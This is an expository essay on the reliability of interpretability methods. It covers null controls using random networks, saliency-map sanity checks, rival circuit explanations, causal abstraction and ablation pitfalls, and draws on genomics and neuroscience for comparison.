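Correcting for the number of tests removes false positives that come from chance, but it doesn't help when a method reliably detects something real and researchers misread what it means. Critics in a dispute over the human genome said researchers had made this mistake.

In 2012 the ENCODE project announced that about 80% of the human genome was functional, meaning that the DNA took part in at least one biochemical event, such as the production of RNA, in at least one type of cell. According to National Geographic's *ENCODE*, the project's 442 scientists ran 24 types of experiment on 147 types of cell. Only about 1.2% of the genome codes for proteins, and many biologists had long thought that most of the rest was junk.

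Dan Graur and colleagues replied to ENCODE in 2013 that activity is not the same as function. Selection removes harmful mutations from DNA that an organism needs, so such DNA evolves slowly. Sandwalk's *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025) quotes a 2011 estimate that only around 5% of the genome shows this sign of selection. ENCODE's definition did not require selected function. It was even looser than causal-role function, because a protein can stick to DNA without contributing to anything the body does.

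W. Ford Doolittle, also in 2013, asked what ENCODE's methods would find in much larger genomes, such as that of the lungfish, which has about 30 times as much DNA as a human. If the methods found many more functional elements in a lungfish, a biologist could conclude that lungfish are more complex than people, that larger genomes spread the same functions over more DNA, or that the methods count many sites that do nothing useful.

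In September 2012, Sean Eddy proposed a direct control for ENCODE, which he had helped plan, according to Scientific American's *Friction over Function*. The control was to put a large amount of random DNA into a cell and run the same experiments on it. Researchers have since tried several approximations, with different results.

- The Finch and Pea's *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (2013), a post by one of the researchers, describes a test of 1,300 short random sequences. Most of them showed regulatory activity.
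- Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, wrote a human gene and its surroundings backwards, about 101,000 letters in all. This kept much of the sequence's composition but destroyed its evolved signals. In yeast, the reversed DNA had around three times as many starting points for RNA as an average stretch of the yeast genome. In mouse stem cells it was silent.
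- Brett Adey and Austen Ganley studied human cells containing 35 million letters of plant DNA, which should mean nothing to a human cell. Sandwalk relays their finding, unpublished at the time, that the plant DNA had about 80% as many starting points per thousand letters as human non-coding DNA.

The plant result suggests that most of this activity in human cells can be explained without an evolved function. It doesn't show which starting points are noise, and some of them may matter a great deal. The silent DNA in mouse cells suggests that the background rate may vary with the type of cell and the kind of meaningless DNA. Camellato and colleagues tested one short stretch of DNA in one type of mouse cell, so their result doesn't contradict the plant finding. But a biologist who had run only one of these controls would have drawn too general a conclusion.

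### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's answer. Researchers often judged these maps by eye until Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two null controls. First, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, working back from the output layer, and checked whether the map changed. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that there was no true relation between images and labels to learn, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels.

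The simplest map, the gradient, measures how much the network's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. This map changed substantially under both controls. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces cleaner pictures, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained network. The outline of a bird in such a map came from the photograph, even though it looks like a good explanation of why the network answered "bird".

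Two other methods multiply the gradient by the input. In their maps, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original map. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed the change in signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task could produce such failures. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a map for a random network may highlight the digit, as a correct map for a trained network does.

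The researchers therefore made pictures containing a digit and sometimes a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each network needed, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. So the method can reflect what a network has learned, although on the original task its maps still look the same with or without learning. The plain gradient also passed the new test, so the test gave no reason to prefer it over Guided Backpropagation.

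### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a similar control to language models. They trained sparse autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models, and on three kinds of random counterpart:

1. The model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance.
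2. The same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the start) and the output matrix left in place.
3. The model as it was before any training.

They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

A larger language model described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, based on the texts that activated each feature most. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the chance that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the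 trained version.

Some descriptions of features in random networks were accurate. In the untrained model, one feature fired on the word "papers", whether academic, legal or abrasive, and its description mentioned that word. Other descriptions were just-so stories. A feature in a fully randomised model fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its automatic description was of nouns for people or entities with authority.

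Features like these can arise without learning because a network, even a random one, starts each occurrence of a token from the same vector. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of properties of the text, nearly all of them zero, and $D$ gives each property a direction. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the list $z$ is the same, so an autoencoder may still recover it. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small artificial examples, those steps preserved this structure and sometimes made the data look even sparser. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers. Giving a token a new vector each time it appears removes the consistency, which fits the near-chance scores on noise.

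Heap and colleagues' result counts against citing a high average description score as evidence that features were learned. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, because the trained and random models differed in a way the scores didn't reflect. In the trained model, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, and some of them still matched their descriptions. Features in the random models mostly fired on only one or a few tokens at every depth.

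### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues, who named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after the fish, turned the null control into a statistical test. Choose a score $T$ for how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. Apply the method to the trained network to get $T_{\text{obs}}$, then to $B$ random networks. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B + 1}$$

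Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal activity of BERT, an early Google language model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomised copies. This is probably because a random network preserves a good deal of information about which words a review contains, and words like "terrible" strongly suggest that a review is negative.

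Other findings survived the comparison with random copies. Probes for parts of speech still did better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, though by a smaller margin than over a simple baseline. In a small Pythia model, the researchers probed for the latitude and longitude of named places. The token embeddings already carried some of this information, so the researchers kept them and randomised only the later parts of the network. Probes on the trained model's final layers still did clearly better than probes on this partly randomised copy.

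Twenty random networks allow only a coarse test. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer is significant at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. If one random network does as well, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. The sentiment result therefore doesn't show learning, but it is only weak evidence that there was none. Testing BERT's 12 layers also raises the problem of multiple comparisons, as in the salmon study. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 random networks.

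Méloux and colleagues consider beating random networks "a very low bar". They propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like an average calculated from a sample. The researcher first specifies the questions that an explanation should answer, the candidate explanations, and a measure of error. The overall error of a candidate $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

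where $q$ is a question drawn from the specified range and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are.

For the indirect-object circuit, one question could be how far the logit difference falls when a researcher ablates a given set of heads. The candidates would be different circuits, and $D$ would be the gap between a circuit's score and the network's. Wang and colleagues ask questions of this type in their completeness test. Nobody can try every set of heads on every prompt, so the measured error is an estimate, and another sample might favour another circuit. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the range of explanations that fit the evidence, much as they would report a confidence interval for a clinical trial.

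More data will narrow the range of candidate explanations only if the questions researchers ask can distinguish between them. Méloux and colleagues argue that in many common uses of interpretability methods the questions can't do this, so a statistical correction like the one in the dead salmon study won't be enough. Their framework doesn't tell researchers which questions to choose, but it makes the choice explicit, so readers can see which alternatives a circuit has been tested against.

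### What a failed control proves

When a method does as well on a random network as on a trained one, its success on the trained network is only weak evidence of a learned mechanism. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of learned features and 76% of features in a random network get good description scores. A good score then multiplies the odds that a feature is learned by 0.80/0.76, or about 1.05, which raises a probability of 50% to about 51%. This calculation assumes that the random network's features are typical of unlearned ones. Other kinds of evidence can still support the claim that a mechanism was learned, such as an intervention that produces a surprising result the explanation predicted.

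An account of a random network can also be true. The "papers" feature, for example, did respond to "papers". Adebayo and colleagues point to earlier work in which randomly initialised image networks, fitted to a single picture, could remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. The architecture alone therefore contributes something useful. Even if a method describes this contribution correctly, a researcher who credits it to training is mistaken. Of the five readings of "this head moves the name", a failed control most weakens the last, that training produced the head for this effect. It may not affect the first, that the information is present.

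Passing a control shows only that the method's output depends on what the researcher randomised, such as the network's weights. The explanation may still be wrong, because a wrong explanation can depend on the weights as much as a correct one.

### Choosing a control

Lan and colleagues list missing null baselines as a common pitfall and advise researchers to check that a method's results get worse on these baselines. Which baseline to use depends on the claim.

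| Control | What it keeps | What it can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture and inputs | Results that come from the architecture or the data | The network can't do the task |
| Shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and some form of training | Results that don't depend on the true answers | Memorising may differ from ordinary learning |
| Random circuits of equal size | The trained network and its task | Circuits no better than an arbitrary choice of parts | Often easy to beat |
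| Training on another task | Architecture and successful learning | Results not specific to the claimed task | Two tasks may share a real mechanism |

The scale of random weights matters. Heap and colleagues found that models randomised to match the trained weights' mean and variance resembled the trained model more than the original untrained model did. A researcher who used only the untrained model might attribute a difference to learning when it comes from the size of the weights. Random weights work less well as a control for a whole circuit, because GPT-2 small with random weights would have no reliable preference for "Mary" to explain. They are better suited to testing claims about single parts, such as whether a feature matches its description.

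Language models learn from text without separate labels, but researchers can still shuffle the labels they use to fit a probe or a direction. Eftekharizadeh did this with the expert's cue, and the shuffled version produced most of the same effect.

Random circuits test whether a researcher's choice of components matters, within a network that can do the task. But if someone draws 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random, the chance of including all three Name Movers is

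$$\frac{26 \times 25 \times 24}{144 \times 143 \times 142} \approx 0.005$$

or about 1 in 190. A circuit could therefore beat most random ones because it contains a few important heads, even if the account of the other 23 is wrong. A harder comparison would keep the Name Movers in every random circuit and vary the rest.

Training a network on another task comes closest to testing what a part is for. Yona and Greenfeld's two networks were trained on the same kind of pictures, and both learned their tasks, so only the difference in task could explain why the highlighted object changed. A researcher could test the Name Movers in a similar way by training a small model on text with no sentences about giving. If heads that copy names still appeared, their purpose would not be to identify indirect objects.

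## When several explanations fit the same behaviour

An explanation can pass all of these controls and still have rivals that pass them too, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Statisticians have a precise version of it. Suppose $y = (a + b)x$. Measuring $x$ and $y$ can show that $a + b = 5$, but not whether $a$ is 2 or 4, so $a$ is not identifiable. Similarly, a circuit explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria.

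Two explanations can differ without being incompatible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible only if they cover the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They wanted to know how many incompatible explanations could meet the field's own criteria.

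### Counting every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of GPT-2 small, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways, with different intermediate steps. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and accept either.

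One common strategy is to locate a circuit and then interpret it, as Wang and colleagues did. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logical operation that matched its activity. On average, about 536 complete sets of labels fitted each circuit perfectly.

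The other strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry out its steps. The researchers tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, with 159 different ways of assigning steps to neurons. A match was perfect if changing the neurons assigned to a step always changed the output as the algorithm predicted.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so there were few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. But when the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. In a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

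Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four operations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for work on language models, which use the same parts for a huge number of tasks.

When several explanations still fit the same behaviour, whether we need to choose between them depends on what we want to use them for. Any explanation that lets us predict or control the network reliably is enough for those purposes. But if we want to know whether a translation model infers gender from profession, we need to know which explanation is right.

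### Causal abstraction

The algorithm-first strategy relies on causal abstraction, a theory of what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task about two pairs of symbols. The answer is "yes" if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

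Here is a simplified network for the task. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ form the left pair, $x_3$ and $x_4$ form the right pair, and each is 0 or 1. Four neurons compute

$$a = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad b = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

$$c = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad d = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

and the network answers "yes" when $|(a + b) - (c + d)| = 0$.

A researcher might propose that $a$ and $b$ together store whether the left pair matches. To test this, the researcher uses an interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to the value it would have on a different input:

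1. Run the network on (1, 1) and (0, 1). The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so $a + b = 0$, $c + d = 1$, and the answer is "no".
2. Run it on (1, 0) and (0, 0), where the left pair doesn't match. Now $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.
3. Run it on the original input again, but with $a$ and $b$ copied from step 2. Now $a + b = 1$ and $c + d = 1$, so the answer is "yes".

The proposed algorithm predicts this, because changing the stored result for the left pair from "match" to "no match" leaves neither pair matching, so the answer should become "yes". A rival proposal, that $a$ and $b$ store the value of $x_1$, fails because $x_1$ is 1 in both inputs, so copying it across should have changed nothing.

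An interchange intervention is the same operation as activation patching, except that the researcher has an algorithm that predicts the result of every swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Trained networks rarely store each quantity in its own neurons. If one neuron holds $u + v$ and another holds $u - v$, neither holds $u$, but half their sum equals $u$. Geiger, Icard and co-workers had earlier trained a network on the pairs task and couldn't find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons. They found the comparisons after rotating the space of neuron activity, which means taking weighted sums of the neurons' activities. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation from examples.

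### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction allows mappings from neurons to variables other than rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, they can align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that no two inputs produce the same state in any layer. It also assumes that every layer can lead to every output and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

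If every input produces a different state, the state identifies the input. A flexible enough mapping can therefore recover the input, calculate whatever value the algorithm needs at that point, and convert the result of any swap into a state that produces the required answer. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They used Pythia models of several sizes and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task, with one intermediate variable for the order of the names. A flexible mapping reached essentially 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a network trained on the pairs task, a linear mapping (in effect a rotation) fitted the algorithm much worse in the third layer than in earlier layers, which seems to show where the network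 stores the comparisons. With a flexible mapping, the difference between layers disappeared because the fit was almost perfect in all of them.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in philosophy when they argued that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation, if computation is defined loosely enough. The usual response was to require the mapping from physical states to computational states to respect cause and effect as well as the sequence of states. Sutter and colleagues' mappings meet that requirement but are still too permissive.

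Researchers can respond by allowing only linear mappings. The theorem then no longer applies, and alignment can fail again. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear mapping's accuracy rose during training, roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But researchers need a reason for the restriction beyond the sensible-looking results it produces.

One possible reason is that networks store information linearly. Many studies have found linear representations in language models, but most of them looked only for linear ones. Researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. Geiger and colleagues know of no confirmed case of a language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. This supports the restriction to linear representations, but only weakly if few people have looked for non-linear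 ones.

Another reason to expect networks to store information linearly is that later parts of a network can easily use information stored that way, since each of them begins by taking weighted sums. Linear storage isn't necessary, though, because a network can also decode information over several layers.

Geiger and colleagues defend a third reason, based on prediction. They accept that an unrestricted mapping shows, in a minimal sense, that a network implements an algorithm, but they deny that this explains much. We usually want to know what a network will do on untested inputs, and an algorithm helps with that only if the network processes those inputs in the same way. For example, a model that compares two prices by a general method should still succeed when the prices are in Turkish lira. A mapping that memorises the right swaps gives no reason to expect this.

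Prediction on new inputs seems the best of the three, because a mapping can fail it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. However, prediction doesn't justify linear mappings in particular. A non-linear mapping that kept working on new inputs would deserve to be taken just as seriously, and two algorithms could both predict well.

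### Two accounts of group multiplication

The rival explanations described so far came from researchers who were looking for them. In another case, two teams each believed a different explanation of how the same kind of network works.

Each network learns to multiply two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. This means finding the single permutation that has the same effect as performing one and then the other. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called $S_5$. The network has a single hidden layer, and there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so this ought to be an easy case.

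Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation $x$ by a matrix $\rho(x)$ so that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. On this account, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $z$ the score

$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(xyz^{-1})\big)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $z$ is the product $xy$. The main evidence was that each neuron's response to an input was a weighted sum of the entries of one such matrix.

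In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up but proposed instead that the network sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that move object 1 to place 5.

Their simplest neuron depends on parity. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes, and the product of two permutations is odd when exactly one of them is odd. An even permutation on the left adds 1 to the neuron's input and an odd one subtracts 1, while on the right the signs are reversed. If the parities match, the total is 0. If the left is even and the right is odd, the total is 2 and the neuron fires. If the left is odd and the right is even, the total is −2, which the neuron turns into 0, so a second neuron with the opposite signs has to detect that case.

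Other neurons track positions. A product of two permutations moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when the permutation applied first moves it to some place $k$ and the other moves whatever is at $k$ to place 5. A neuron can detect this by giving each permutation a value of −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, chosen so that the two values cancel in exactly those cases. With neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place, the network can work out the whole product.

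Lan and colleagues argue that the field needs better auditing, noting that both accounts appeared in peer-reviewed papers. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with a series of interventions.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Each neuron's responses were weighted sums of matrix entries and were also nearly constant within cosets. Neither account specified how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the network multiplies matrices, and Stander and colleagues' description allowed many choices of weights, some of which would make a network perform badly.

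According to Wu and colleagues, the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. The representation they focused on has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and every permutation of the five objects permutes the vectors in the same way. The network needs at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, or 25 in all. Any function with both the property that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues noticed must come from such a set of vectors.

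This account also explained why networks learned one representation much more often than another, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed even though both used matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the less common representation needs a set of at least 10 vectors, and so 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the other.

### Proofs as a measure of explanation

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by turning each into a compact proof, the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour. Here the proof has to be faster than running the model on all 14,400 inputs.

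Their method builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a lower limit on the margin, which is how far the correct answer leads every other answer in the idealised network. It also calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If

$$\text{margin} > \text{largest possible difference}$$

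then the real network must get that input right. With a margin of 3 and a possible difference of 2, the answer is certain to be correct. With a possible difference of 4, the method proves nothing, even if the network is in fact right. The share of inputs that pass is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Checking every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, while the proof based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for roughly half. The proof based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network.

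In many of the networks where their own proof failed, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from their account, such as missing pairs of vectors. All the networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so checking for those properties alone would not have shown that some networks worked differently.

Wu and colleagues took a network that the coset account couldn't fit and repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on it. The results were in the same direction as before, so the original results were weak evidence for the coset account.

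A poor guarantee is also weak evidence against an explanation, because it may reflect how someone translated the informal account into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about the coset account may have been unnecessarily pessimistic. The method also favours complete explanations, so a correct description of part of a mechanism can score zero.

### Rival accounts of arithmetic

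Researchers have also given different accounts of how language models add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes rules of thumb, in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the logits of the answers that fit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposes that models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining angles. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit.

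These accounts could largely describe the same thing. For example, in 36 + 59, if a full turn of a circle stands for 10, then 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Adding the angles gives 1.5 turns, which is the same position as 0.5, so the sum ends in 5. If another pathway places the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 implements a rule of thumb, and it could get that information from the angle.

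The accounts conflict over how the last digit arises. A model might combine angles by a general procedure, or it might have memorised that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Changing only the angle that represents one of the numbers would help to tell these apart, because a general procedure should then give the appropriate new digit for any pair of numbers, including pairs that are rare in the training text. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because Nikankin and colleagues studied the open models GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which only the third study examined, may add differently.

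The helix matters for the dispute about mappings too. Sutter and colleagues cite it among the evidence that models don't store everything linearly.

### Neuron groups in language models

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested how far the problem extends to trained language models. It started with an example from Cammarata's essay on neurons. Removing a group of 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B made the model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar", while removing 18 random neurons did not. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not that all 18 neurons are needed or that no other group would have the same effect.

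Yavuz used three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all. The models were given two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", which requires getting from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz ran the model on a question about the first step alone and copied the activity of the 12 neurons into its run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (here, "Simba") above the correct one. Copying the activity of 12 random neurons instead never had this effect.

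Changing the preferred answer rarely required the whole group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These models may each contain a single mechanism rather than two separate ones. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2.5 points and each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 1. Any three neurons will then change the answer. There are 220 such subsets, and up to four of them can be chosen without overlap, but all 12 neurons may still belong to one mechanism. Yavuz found that adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90), so something like this was probably happening.

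It would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the correct answer had a small lead, and in 4 of 13 where it had a larger one. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the exact difference needs confirmation.

In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a smaller model that seemed to store knowledge about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on questions about other capitals made almost no difference. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so they probably supplied something the model needed for any question of this kind, which would also explain the effect of setting them to zero.

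### Different circuits for the same task

Yavuz cites a stronger claim, that largely different circuits can perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could perform the indirect-object task when every other connection was set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those used by either. On eight other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11%.

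Chen and colleagues argue that the two circuits are alternative mechanisms active at the same time, unlike the Backup Name Movers, which take over after an ablation. Their results leave some doubt about this. When they removed the first circuit from the network, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. So the second circuit either depends heavily on the 96 connections it shares with the first, or works properly only when the rest of the network is inactive. Either way, it is not an independent mechanism in the intact network.

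The circuits also have more in common than the small overlap suggests. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections of this kind, so two random sets of these sizes would share about

$$\frac{1158 \times 1289}{32500} \approx 46$$

and the actual number was twice that. When Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times without the penalty, 20 connections appeared in every circuit, where chance alone would give none.

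The researchers reduced a shared core of 11 connections to three, which on their own produced the right name 86.7% of the time. No single one was essential, since removing any one of them from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When they searched separately for each order of the names, the researchers also found accurate circuits that included none of the three.

The three connections run from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed head 10.7 as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the logits of names. A possible explanation is that, without its other inputs, the head spreads its attention evenly and lowers each name's logit once for every time the name occurs. The giver's name occurs twice and the recipient's only once, so the recipient's name would end up with the higher logit. If so, the circuit should do much worse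 when the recipient's name is repeated as well. It would also be a shortcut that exists only because the researchers switched off everything else, and we would learn little from it about how GPT-2 normally does the task.

How many different circuits can explain the same behaviour depends partly on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with a method called Edge Pruning. When the circuits only had to do the task, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when they instead had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. The stricter requirement ruled out many of the alternatives, but the circuits that met it could still differ in most of their connections.

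## What removing or replacing a component shows

The shortcut through head 10.7 may exist only because of the ablations that revealed it. Every ablation or patch raises a similar worry, because it shows how a network behaves after one particular change, on particular inputs, while researchers want to know how the unmodified network works. Whether they can infer this from the result depends on how the remaining components respond to the change.

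### Two small networks

Suppose components A and B each output 1 when they detect a repeated name, and the network's score for the recipient's name is $3\max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two outputs. Either component alone is enough for a score of 3. Now suppose B outputs $1 - a$, so it outputs 1 only when A outputs 0, and the score is $3(a + b)$.

| Ablated | Both always active | B active only when A is silent |
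|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, a researcher who ablates one component at a time will conclude that neither component matters. Ablating both together corrects that mistake but doesn't distinguish the two networks. To tell them apart, the researcher has to read B's output during an ordinary run, when it is 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

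Patching in the other direction suggests that A is sufficient, whereas removing A suggests that it is irrelevant. On a prompt with no repeated name, both components of the first network output 0 and the score is 0. Copying in either component's output from a clean run raises the score to 3.

Animal brains show the same pattern. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion studies, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently losing one causes only temporary difficulties, but losing both causes lasting ones.

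The opposite mistake is to attribute a specific role to a component that has none. Suppose a network does three tasks, and its score on each is the output of a task-specific part multiplied by that of a shared component G, whose output is 1 on every input. The normal scores are 3 for choosing names, 2 for closing quotation marks and 4 for recalling capitals. Setting G to zero reduces all three scores to 0, while setting the name-choosing part to zero reduces only the first. If the researcher tests only names, the two results are identical, and G looks like a name mover.

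Mean ablation makes G look irrelevant instead, because G's average output is also 1 and replacing its output with that average changes nothing. Yavuz's 12 neurons for capital cities behaved much like G.

Testing more tasks would expose G, but it doesn't always reveal what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Of these transistors, 1,565 made no difference when disabled, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped only one or two.

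Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that one of its transistors was specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this "grossly misleading", since the transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and a different set of games would probably single out different transistors. They suggest the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. Circuit researchers try something similar by choosing a narrow task, but even a simple sentence about Mary and John requires grammar, memory for names and much else.

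### When removal disturbs other parts

Removing a part can also stop another part from doing its own job. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied Nif, a small area of the zebra finch brain that sends signals to another area, HVC. They used a drug to silence Nif in five adult males. The birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs were so degraded that they resembled the babbling of young birds. On its own, this result suggests that Nif helps to produce the song.

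But when the researchers destroyed Nif permanently in five other birds, the birds began singing again two days later, with songs close to normal. They hadn't sung in between, so they can't have relearned the song by practice. Injecting the drug just above Nif, nearer to HVC, did not affect singing, so leakage into HVC doesn't explain the drug's effect.

To see what had happened in between, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds where this worked, HVC's activity fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. Song was reliably normal again by the second day. The sudden loss of input had apparently left HVC temporarily unable to function normally. The recovery shows that the song's pattern isn't stored in Nif, though Nif may still influence HVC in a healthy bird.

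An ablated model's weights stay fixed, so the model does not adjust over time as the birds' HVC did over two days. If removing a head disrupts a later head by giving it input that never occurred in training, the disruption lasts as long as the ablation does.

### Self-repair in language models

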